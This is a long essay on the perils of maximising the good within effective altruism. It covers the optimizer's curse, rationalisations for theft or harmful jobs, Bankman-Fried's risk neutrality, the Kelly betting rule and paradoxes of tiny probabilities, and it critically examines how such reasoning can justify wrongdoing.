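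The same thing happens when people pursue a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they care about. Ord's example is a government target for hospital waiting times. The target works fairly well at first, but staff who sacrifice everything else to meet it will rush patients through, and care gets worse while the figures improve. The repeat enrolments at New Incentives are a small example, because a donor who judged the charity by enrolments alone would have overestimated how many children it reached.

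Ord argues that even a person who is certain that only happiness matters has a reason to stop short of maximising it, because they work with people who value other things. If two friends are each about to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a political dispute, their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both do better by giving the $2,000 to a third charity they both like. People make such bargains only with those they trust, and they have little reason to trust a colleague who would sacrifice everyone else's values for a slight increase in overall happiness.

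### Why the best-looking charity disappoints

Maximising can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the goal. Suppose a donor estimates the value of many charities, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The top-ranked charity is probably better than average, but an overestimate probably also helped it rank first, so the donor will tend to expect too much from it.

This effect got its name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, which means about two-thirds of them usually fall within 1 of the true value. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the option that looks best is overestimated by that much. When the true values are one unit apart, people who trust the estimates pick the best option 73% of the time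 but still overestimate the value of their choice by 0.54 on average. The paper originally gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader spotted a mistake in their simulation.

The effect is much larger when there are many options and the evidence is poor. For example, a researcher might compare 100 charities whose true values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 5.

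- The estimates vary because the charities differ and because the researcher makes errors, so their standard deviation is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.39.
- The highest of 100 values drawn from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top estimate is therefore about 10 + 2.51 × 5.39 = 23.5.
- Real differences account for only 2² ÷ (2² + 5²) = 4/29 of the variation, or 13.8%. On average, only that share of the top charity's lead is real, so its expected true value is 10 + 0.138 × 13.5, or about 11.9.

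The donor expects 23.5 but gets about half that. The best of the 100 charities is worth only about 15 on average, so almost certainly none of them is worth 23.5.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would have expected before seeing the evidence. The adjusted value is the estimate multiplied by a weight, plus the prior multiplied by one minus that weight. Here the weight is 0.138 and the prior is 10, so the donor should expect the top charity's value to be 0.138 × 23.5 + 0.862 × 10 = 11.9.

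If every estimate is equally unreliable, the adjustment lowers how much good the donor should expect but doesn't change the ranking. The top charity is still the best bet, because 11.9 is more than 10. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chooser is too optimistic but has not necessarily chosen badly.

The ranking does change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose researchers have studied another charity closely and estimate its value at 14, with an error whose standard deviation is only 1. That estimate gets a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the charity's adjusted value is 13.2. The donor should choose it over the charity that scored 23.5.

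In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) simulated a choice between 15 well-studied programmes and 15 speculative ones, whose estimates had errors four times as large. Both kinds were equally good on average. Picking the highest estimate led to a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives, and adjusting all the estimates for their uncertainty did better still. Well-studied programmes will not always win, because speculative ones deserve a smaller discount when their true value varies more.

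Karnofsky had recommended this kind of adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), though he did not mention the curse by name. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Almost everyone would trust the second. He pointed to a beer-rating website that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the equivalent formula for charities.

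Karnofsky criticised donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave to whichever charity scored highest. He thought this method also rewarded secrecy, because a charity could announce that it worked on the highest-scoring programme and publish nothing that might show it was achieving less than its score suggested.

### Whether a careful maximiser would avoid all this

Ord replied in a comment under the 2011 essay that Karnofsky was confusing two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Ord thought Karnofsky had shown only that people should not use raw figures.

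In principle Ord is right. The figure of 11.9 is the top charity's expected value, and a donor who chooses the highest adjusted figure is still maximising. The same is true of the quarter circle, where someone who gives the second good a tenth of the total weight would stop at 99.4% of the first and keep 11% of the second.

But people who understood that weak estimates should be discounted did not always discount them. Ord said that Giving What We Can had done so informally since before its launch in 2009. Karnofsky answered that its recommendations seemed to follow the order of one published set of raw estimates. Ord said that the organisation quoted the raw numbers because it had not calculated any others. Soon afterwards, GiveWell's staff found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates, according to its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

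It is also hard to know how large the correction should be. In the example of 100 charities, the true values had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors had one of 5. If these were swapped, the estimates would look the same, but the top charity would be worth about 21.6 instead of 11.9. The donor cannot tell from the estimates which case is true, and someone who is fond of the top charity can simply assume that the errors are small. David Barry, a reader of the 2011 essay, showed how much the correction depends on such assumptions. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and supposed that this was near the best end of the range. The typical charity's cost per life would then be about $4,500 if most charities' costs lay within a factor of 10,000 of one another, and about $260 if they lay within a factor of ten.

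Karnofsky's answer was to rely on judgement and to prefer charities with strong evidence, though he admitted that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want. Gut feeling is also subject to the curse. The blog Coverage Critic (2019) noted that a funder who compares opportunities informally is still choosing among uncertain options, and titotal thinks that replacing a calculation with a feeling probably makes the errors larger.

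GiveWell makes no formal correction for the optimiser's curse and relies on close checking and on discounts like the one it applied to deworming. titotal doubts that this is enough, because close checking does not make two estimates equally reliable. He does approve of limiting the Top Charities list to programmes with many trials behind them. Other groups in the movement had barely discussed the problem, which is worrying because they often work on causes with much weaker evidence, where the curse should be worse.

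Karnofsky considered a similar defence in his 2022 essay, that a sensible maximiser would be trustworthy, keep options open and respect other people's values because doing so serves almost any goal in the long run. He agreed that it probably does, but doubted that anyone could prove it well enough to convince nearly everyone. If one member in five decided otherwise, the whole community would become harder to trust.

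He added that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. Even if ruthless behaviour reduces the total good, urging thousands of people to maximise the good may make some of them ruthless, and the harm is done even if they misunderstood the goal. Because the movement tries to spread its ideas widely, its founders have to consider how people will act on the message as well as whether it is correct.

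One of the people behind an online textbook on utilitarianism preferred to keep the principle and stress the practical reasons for caution, because they think the principle is correct and that it is more honest to say so. Another respondent cited a more drastic remedy from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that utilitarians might do more good if they came to believe some other moral theory. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had suggested that a few people might hold the doctrine without spreading it, which Bernard Williams later labelled "Government House utilitarianism". A movement that publicly recruits students and donors cannot keep its doctrine to a few people, so it has to hope that newcomers take in the warnings along with the goal.

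## Whether doing the most good permits breaking ordinary rules

Holden Karnofsky worried that some people trying to maximise the good would persuade themselves that the goal justified lying. A common answer is that dishonesty does more harm than good in the long run, so a sensible maximiser would stay honest. But that answer relies on a calculation usually made by the person who is tempted to lie.

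### A theft that seems to pay

Suppose an accountant could take $1 million from her employer and give it to a charity that buys malaria nets. If the theft were discovered, donors would lose faith in the causes she supports and charities would lose $10 million. Suppose also that the charity would keep the stolen money even then. In practice it might have to return it, as charities did in 2011 with $200,000 from the convicted fraudster Tom Petters.

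The expected gain to charity is $1 million minus the chance of exposure times $10 million.

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss from exposure | Expected result for charity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 million | minus $2 million |
| 10% | $1 million | zero |
| 5% | $0.5 million | plus $0.5 million |
| 1% | $0.1 million | plus $0.9 million |

Whether the theft looks good or bad depends on the accountant's own estimate of how likely she is to be caught. She already likes the plan when she makes that estimate, and she cannot ask a colleague to check her estimate without revealing what she intends.

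Honest people can make this mistake too. Suppose 100 people each consider such a theft. The true chance of exposure is 30%, and their honest guesses scatter around that figure. Ten guess less than 10% and go ahead. Together they can expect to cost charities $20 million. The people who act are the ones who guessed too low, just as the charity at the top of a ranking is often one that somebody overestimated.

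The table leaves out the employer's loss. A consequentialist would include it, but it might hardly matter. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, by the career advisers 80,000 Hours, estimates that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does as much good as $80 given to randomly chosen Americans. If the employer's owners are ordinary Americans, their loss of $1 million counts for only as much as $12,500 in donations to the foundation, and at a 5% risk the theft still seems to do more good than harm. Most people would object that the money belonged to the owners, however little they needed it.

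### Limits that do not depend on the sum

Someone who accepts a side constraint against stealing rules out theft without weighing its benefits and harms. 80,000 Hours gives the example of killing one person and using the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, even though four more people would live. A side constraint is a strong protection against self-deception because it does not depend on the tempted person's estimates, so an accountant must not steal even if she is certain that nobody will catch her.

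Few philosophers think moral rules are absolute, however. Most would accept killing one person to save 100,000. 80,000 Hours reads the literature as suggesting that many people think breaking a moral rule becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times the harms. People closer to consequentialism might accept 10 times, and stricter people might require more than 1,000. If rules have such thresholds, whether breaking one is permissible depends partly on estimates of the benefits and harms.

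A high threshold still helps. At a 5% risk, the accountant expects $1 million of benefit against $500,000 of harm from exposure, a ratio of only two to one. Even if she ignored her employer's loss, she would have to believe that the chance of exposure was below one in 1,000 to reach 100 to one. But she could pass almost any threshold by exaggerating the benefit, for example by believing that her $1 million would help prevent a global catastrophe.

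A strict consequentialist also cannot simply adopt a side constraint. William MacAskill and Theron Pummer could add "without violating constraints" to the definition of effective altruism because the movement does not require its members to be consequentialists. Anyone who thinks only outcomes matter needs another reason not to steal, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Rules that usually pay

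The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the critical level, a person with plenty of time and information works out which principles would do the most good. At the intuitive level, people follow those principles, such as not stealing. Hare imagined an archangel who could think critically all the time because it knew everything and had no bias. People are hurried, ignorant and inclined to favour themselves, so he thought they should usually keep to their principles.

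This is good advice for the accountant if she has taken it to heart before she is tempted. But Hare also said that people need critical thinking when their principles conflict, and she could easily say that hers do, since she believes both that stealing is wrong and that she ought to save lives. She would then feel entitled to weigh the consequences, and her decision would again depend on her guess about whether the theft would be exposed.

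Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), distinguished the standard that makes an act right from the method a person should use to decide what to do. He imagined a husband, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she seems low, although the fare could have helped to pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip may be wrong by the consequentialist standard, but Juan may still have the best character for him to have, because if he weighed every visit against a well, he might be a worse husband and do less good over his life.

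The same reasoning applies to honesty. An honest accountant might once pass up a theft that would have done more good, and still do more good over her life than if she were willing to steal. Railton's distinction gives her a strong reason not to calculate, but the theft she passed up would still have been right by his standard. Someone confident enough could conclude that some thefts are right and that the only difficulty is recognising them.

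In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. If nearly everyone felt free to steal whenever they thought it would do more good, nobody's savings would be safe. The best rules therefore forbid such theft, even by an accountant who could hide it.

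The usual objection is that if rules matter only because of their results, it is irrational to keep one when breaking it would have better results. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship". Hooker replies that he defends his theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, not because he starts from a duty to produce the best results. His rule against theft can therefore hold even when stealing would do more good, but only because he has given up the idea that people must always do the most good. He also allows people to break other rules to prevent a disaster, and someone could argue that malaria is one.

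### Distrusting one's own reasons

The best-known safeguard among early effective altruists against breaking rules for the greater good came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning. His *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) argued that people run on "corrupted hardware". Evolution may have shaped us to believe sincerely that we are seizing power for everyone's benefit and then to use it for our own. If so, feeling that a selfless reason justifies breaking a rule is weak evidence that it does.

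An invented example shows how weak a person's belief that a theft is justified could be as evidence that it is. Suppose that 1 in 100 tempting thefts would do more good than harm. People approve 90% of these, but because they are biased in their own favour, they also approve 20% of the others. Out of 10,000 tempting thefts, they would approve 90 of the 100 good ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only about 4% of the 2,070 thefts they approved would be justified. Someone who knew this would do better to refuse every time, even though she would occasionally refuse a good one.

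Yudkowsky's rule forbids cheating to gain power even if it really would benefit the whole group. He worded it this way because, if it only covered cases where cheating *seemed* to help, people would reply that in their case it really did. He thought consequentialists should adopt such rules because human judgement is unreliable, not because the rules are fundamental moral truths. He said he did not steal from banks to fund his own altruistic projects. He did not think an artificial mind that made accurate estimates would have to follow such rules.

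This argument deals with the accountant's problem more directly than Hare's or Railton's, because it explains why her guess deserves so little trust. Its weakness is that she has to believe it applies to her. If she thinks she has learned to correct for her biases, she may decide the rule is for other people. A movement that encourages its members to make careful forecasts and practise spotting their own errors may attract some who think this way, although nobody seems to have tested this. The best protection is to treat any confidence that one is an exception as another symptom of the bias.

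### When nobody would find out

People who follow a rule for its benefits can have reason to keep following it in some cases where breaking it seems better. Much of the value of honesty comes from other people relying on it. Employers let an accountant handle their money because they expect her not to steal it even when she has a use for it. If they thought she reconsidered every morning whether to steal, they would not hire her. She therefore gets the benefits of being trustworthy only if she is willing to stay honest even when honesty leaves her worse off.

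That reason is much weaker when nobody else would know. If the chance of exposure were zero, her employer would still trust her, her causes would keep their donors, and the charity would have $1 million more. Yudkowsky's argument would still give her reason to doubt that the chance was zero, but a consequentialist who was certain of it would have little reason to refuse.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick concluded that on utilitarian grounds it may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly. He added that this idea "should itself be kept comparatively secret" because people would abuse it.

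In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick. They accepted that consequentialists have strong reasons to be open about ethics in most circumstances, but thought that consequentialism implies some exceptions. They thought these exceptions help explain why we can disapprove of some of the theory's implications and still have good reason to accept it. If it can be right to do something and also right to condemn it in public, disapproval does not prove that the act was wrong.

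Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) explains that act-consequentialists judge blaming and recommending, like any other act, by their consequences. On this view, a person may do right by stealing and also do right by advising everyone against it, even in private. Hooker thinks moral rules must be ones that people could acknowledge and teach openly. This requirement would rule out stealing in secret, but a strict consequentialist has no reason to accept it unless openness does more good.

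Outsiders cannot tell whether a movement associated with the doctrine is sincere in its public statements. The economist Bryan Caplan has accused Singer of telling a "noble lie" by praising rich donors who give far less than utilitarianism demands, so as not to discourage them. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan claims that an interview Singer gave about secrecy confirmed this. The accusation concerns how much people must give, not theft, and Singer has been open about the doctrine, publishing a defence of it and telling the interviewer's listeners to buy the book. Still, people who know the doctrine have some reason to doubt a consequentialist who promises never to lie for the greater good.

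### What the movement told its members

In 2017, before FTX was founded, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* listed integrity as one of five guiding principles. Members should "strive to be honest and trustworthy" and follow the rules of good conduct that allow communities to thrive. Eleven organisations endorsed the principles, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, as did Singer, Karnofsky and Toby Ord.

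This text counts against the claim that the movement taught its members to lie for the greater good. But it justifies honesty by saying that trust, cooperation and accurate information "are essential to doing good", and it adds that members' actions reflect on the movement's reputation. These reasons depend on the benefits of honesty, so they provide little help to someone who thinks a particular lie would do more good and stay hidden. Sam Bankman-Fried's colleague Caroline Ellison later testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit his utilitarian outlook.

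The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* now names four central principles: caring about how many people an action helps, impartiality, a truth-seeking attitude, and recognising trade-offs. Integrity is not among them. Zachary Robinson, the organisation's chief executive, explained in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (2024) that integrity is extremely important but less particular to effective altruism, since many other communities would also embrace it. He was describing what made the movement distinctive, and his reason is a fair one for that purpose. It is a weaker reason for a list meant to guide behaviour, because a movement devoted to doing the most good may need more reminders about honesty than others do.

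The same page also lists ideas in which the organisation is less confident. One is consequentialism, meaning a concern mainly with outcomes when deciding how to help, and a note in brackets adds that members want to avoid "ends justify the means" reasoning. When staff updated the movement's online introduction to match the four principles, they accidentally left out a paragraph on cooperation. After members complained, staff put one back that asks for high standards of honesty and integrity and rejects the idea that the ends justify the means. The prohibition is now more explicit, but it comes without an argument that would persuade a member who thought the ends did justify the means.

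### Jobs that do harm

Theft is rare, but many effective altruists have had to decide whether to take a job that harms people in order to donate the salary. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), MacAskill argues that if a graduate turns down a job speculating on wheat, the firm will hire someone else, who will do about the same harm and probably donate less. The graduate should therefore mainly compare how much each of them would donate.

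In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer extended the argument to a soldier who must choose between guarding a death camp and going to the front. If he chooses the front, he will probably die, and a sadist may take his place at the camp. Singer thought that, from a consequentialist point of view, the soldier should first ask whether his choice would make any difference.

The argument is partly right, because it is a mistake to claim credit or blame for things that would have happened anyway. But it assumes that the employer will find an equally harmful replacement, and one more applicant can also mean one more trader. The same reasoning would also justify theft. If a crooked colleague were about to steal the accountant's $1 million, she could reason that she should steal it first and give it to charity. The columnist Kenan Malik similarly objected in 2023 that someone could defend Bankman-Fried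 by saying that he at least gave away more than another scammer would have.

Other critics thought MacAskill had set the harm aside too easily. A post on the blog of Oxford University's Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who asked how much the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate to undo the harm, and answered, "More than they have ever made." A contributor to a Harvard blog run by the Petrie-Flom Center (2013) discussed a corporate lawyer who causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. People usually think causing a harm is worse than providing a benefit of the same size is good. For example, it would not be right to bomb a target and kill 100 civilians as a side effect in order to save 101 others. On this view, a financial trader should not take a job if her donations would do only slightly more good than the job does harm.

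80,000 Hours moved towards the critics. 80,000 Hours first published its long article on harmful jobs in June 2017, and MacAskill was one of its authors. It advises that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem greater and someone else would take it anyway. It gives five reasons:

- The job may violate people's rights.
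- It may do hidden damage to the person's character, motivation and reputation, and to the reputation of any movement they belong to.
- People tend to overestimate benefits, especially when they also gain money or status.
- Consequentialism may be false. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards it.
- There is often a harmless job nearby that is almost as good.

The article is more permissive about finance. A trader who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation does as much good as someone who gives $4 million to random Americans. 80,000 Hours estimates the harm from an average finance job at about $70,000 a year, so the benefits are more than 50 times the harm. Because this ratio is below 100, the authors also ask whether the work uses people as a means, lacks their consent, exploits them or is unjust. A hedge fund that profits from other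 willing investors passes these tests, but a mortgage seller who hides the risks from borrowers fails them.

The current version also says that, whatever their job, members should not commit fraud or steal while earning to give, be dishonest to make a better pitch for a charity, or cover up unethical behaviour by someone doing important work. The authors say that the charges against Bankman-Fried made the point about fraud more salient. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, posted on the movement's forum, offered a looser test as a rough guide, which was whether the work is legal. The current version is stricter because much dishonesty is legal.

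This is sound advice, and it combines several of the philosophers' safeguards instead of relying on one. Its gap is an exception for high-stakes work such as national security, where the authors think the benefits may be large enough to outweigh serious harm. They give reducing the risks from AI as an example. They urge caution and case-by-case judgement, but the exception is widest for people who believe their work matters most, and those people may be the least able to judge it calmly.

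### What fanatics have in common

The most extreme believers in a greater good have done enormous harm, and some effective altruists have studied them. In February 2026, David Althaus and his co-authors posted *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the movement's forum. They identified three features of fanatical ideologies: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means necessary. By their count, such ideologies were a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They admit that they are not historians and that some of their classifications are debatable.

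Two of their observations apply to the accountant. They write that most people settle for a good enough result, while fanatics are more likely to maximise by any means. They also point out that ordinary people hold many beliefs without acting on them, and that this inconsistency, along with laziness, keeps people from following harmful ideas to their conclusions. Fanatics lack this protection because they "take ideas seriously". Effective altruists often admire this trait, and it is valuable when it leads someone to give away a tenth of her income, but without moral limits it also removes an ordinary obstacle to theft.

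The comparison with fanatics has limits. On this account, the most dangerous fanatics combine certainty, hatred of an enemy and a willingness to break rules. Effective altruists generally stress how uncertain they are, and their commitment to everyone's welfare is close to the opposite of hatred. An accountant who steals to buy malaria nets shares only the willingness to break rules, and perhaps too much certainty about her own plan. The history of atrocities is weak evidence of how common people like her are.

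One reader objected that the essay focused on the wrong danger. Western governments that saw themselves as rational and liberal encouraged the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. The reader argued that confident, systematic and apparently benevolent worldviews can also lead people to accept great harm, even without a fanatic's hatred. That warning is more relevant to effective altruists, whose mistakes are more likely to come from a persuasive calculation than from hatred.

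## Expected value and very large gambles

Many effective altruists came to believe that people who earn money to give away should take much bigger risks than people who earn it for themselves. The belief starts from sound economics, but Sam Bankman-Fried took it so far that he would not rule out a gamble that could destroy the world.

### Why a donor might gamble

A second million dollars improves most people's lives much less than the first, so someone with $1 million should refuse to stake it all on a coin flip for $2 million. But at GiveWell's estimate of about $4,300 per life, donating $1 million for malaria nets saves about 230 people, and a second million may save nearly as many. A donor who cares only about the number of people saved therefore has no reason to avoid the coin flip, and should take it if the odds are even slightly favourable. This approach, called risk neutrality, ranks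 options by expected value alone, however widely their outcomes vary.

80,000 Hours promoted this view when it interviewed Bankman-Fried in April 2022. In its summary, quoted in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a forum post from the days after FTX collapsed, it compared donating $1 billion for certain with a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. It recommended the gamble as "totally rational" because the expected value is $1.5 billion. In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried agreed, as he thought a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. 80,000 Hours later added a notice that it no longer endorsed him as an example to follow.

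Bankman-Fried gave similar advice to students at Stanford. He told them that if they thought their plan for earning money had more than a 30% chance of working, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough. He thought many of them should choose careers in which the typical result was giving away little or nothing.

His career was a weaker example of risk neutrality than he thought. He had put FTX's chance of success at 20% and thought that success might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Constantin points out in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that almost any founder would take that bet, because very few start-ups have such good prospects and a founder loses fairly little if the company fails. A person doesn't have to be risk neutral to start a company that promising.

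### Where returns diminish

The argument works only if the second billion does as much good as the first. Constantin doubts this, because a charity that receives a huge sum cannot simply do more of the same. Its first employee matters more than its hundredth, and the best projects get their money first. FTX's grant fund supported many small, new organisations, as donors do when no single project can use all their money.

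Bankman-Fried partly conceded this. In a January 2022 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that people would have to invent new ways to spend money before effective altruists could use all they were going to have, but that he could already see good uses for billions a year.

How much this matters depends on how much other donors spend on the same problem. Suppose each doubling of the total spent on a cause does the same amount of good, so that the good done rises with the logarithm of the total. A donor has w dollars to give to a cause on which others spend T, and can first bet all of it at double or nothing. The bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is more than ln(1 + w/T) ÷ ln(1 + 2w/T).

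| Donor's gift | Spent by others | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 billion | just over 50% |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 50.2% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 63% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 79% |

A small donor can therefore be almost risk neutral even though returns diminish, because one gift barely changes the total. Bankman-Fried argued from trillions of dollars of need and of other people's spending, and on that scale he was right about bets of thousands or millions. But Wiblin introduced him as the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, the latter being aimed at the far future. For these causes he was closer to the donors at the bottom of the table, who should be much more careful.

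### The coin game

Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk neutral about the welfare of the whole world. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one we have. Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51.

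| Rounds | Earths if every flip wins | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 706,000 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is only about 1 in 840. All the expected value comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

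The game also has no good place to stop. A risk-neutral player always does better, on average, by playing once more, however many Earths they have won. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything sooner or later, even though each decision to continue looks right.

In Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried accepted Cowen's hypothetical gamble after raising two reservations. He wanted to assume that the two Earths could not affect each other, since people from the first might otherwise settle the second anyway, and he asked how anyone could know the offer was real. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble the world into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence". He admitted that expected values become confusing once infinite amounts of happiness are possible.

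### What gamblers do instead

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money people should stake on a favourable bet that they can repeat many times. For an even-money bet, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so someone with a 51% chance of winning should stake 2% of their money.

Suppose a gambler stakes a share f of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and over a long series about 51% of the bets win. The money therefore grows by a factor of about (1 + f)^0.51 × (1 − f)^0.49 per bet. This factor is largest when f is 0.02 and falls below 1 when f is more than about 0.04, so a gambler who stakes more than that will probably end up poorer even though every bet was favourable. When f is 1, a single loss takes everything.

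Someone who bets 2% of their money on each of ten flips expects to gain only 0.4%, but keeps about 82% of it even if they lose every time. In Cowen's game the player must risk the whole Earth on every flip, so under Kelly's rule they should refuse to play.

More than a year before he spoke to Cowen, Bankman-Fried explained on Twitter why he rejected Kelly's rule. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) reproduces parts of the thread, which he posted on 10 December 2020. He imagined a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. He wrote that Kelly's rule would have someone with $100,000 risk $10,000, but that he would "probably do more like $50k", because the value he put on money was "closer to linear". Someone who makes this bet five times has a 59% chance of losing every time. After five losses, a person who started with $100,000 would have about $59,000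 left if they had staked a tenth of their remaining money each time, and about $3,100 if they had staked half.

A risk-neutral person, who values all dollars equally, would have staked the full $100,000 rather than $50,000, because every dollar staked on that bet returns $1,000 on average. Haghani and White think that most affluent people would put between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth into a bet with only a 1% chance of the same payoff.

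Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, apparently held similar views. Gawker's *Are These Caroline Ellison's Tumblrs?* reported that a blog called worldoptimization was rumoured to be hers, and Constantin treats its remarks on risk as Ellison's. In a February 2021 post, the writer asked whether making double-or-nothing bets forever was infinitely good, and answered "sort of". The writer said most people would not do it because they really did not want to lose all their money, and joked that such people were "lame and not EAs" and that "this blog endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage", meaning betting with borrowed money.

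Ellison's testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023 is firmer evidence. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she said that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it "more than twice as good". A risk-neutral person would be indifferent to that bet if the other side made the world exactly twice as good. Michigan Public (2023) reported that she also recalled him saying he would risk losing $10 million on a coin flip for the chance to win slightly more. The judge cited the coin flip that could destroy the world when he sentenced him, according to Fortune (2024).

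Constantin argues that Bankman-Fried was wrong to treat Kelly's rule as a rule for people who value money logarithmically, because it follows from the arithmetic of repeated bets. Over a long enough series, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed share. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* counters that expected value works perfectly well over many bets and that the mistake is to value every dollar equally. This seems the better diagnosis. After any fixed number of bets, staking everything each time has the highest expected value, because of the tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Kelly's rule therefore gives someone who values all dollars equally no reason to stop, but a large donor shouldn't value them equally, because giving has diminishing returns.

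### Tiny chances of vast value

When Cowen spoke of gambling the world away, he was referring to the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In one version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if tails comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8), and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the game's expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay $1,000 to play, because the chance of getting more than $1,000 back is 1 in 512.

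In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people value money logarithmically. On that assumption the game is worth about $4 to someone with no other money. But the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough, for example $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, because the expected logarithm is then infinite too.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Nick Beckstead, who had run Bankman-Fried's foundation, and Thomas show how hard it is to escape such conclusions. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, ends up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one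 chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, because that person will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. They call someone who refuses at some point timid, because that person turns down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe. They note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are reckless about creating good lives, so Bankman-Fried was not simply misapplying the theory.

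The most natural defence of timidity is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point extra happy years add almost nothing. This may be plausible for one person's life, but it is much less plausible for suffering. A further year of torment does not seem to matter less because many people have already endured one.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines a donor who could spend $2,000 on malaria nets and save one life for certain, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

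Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. If value has a ceiling, how much an extra life is worth depends on how near the world already is to that ceiling. Whether to take a gamble today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, because jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance.

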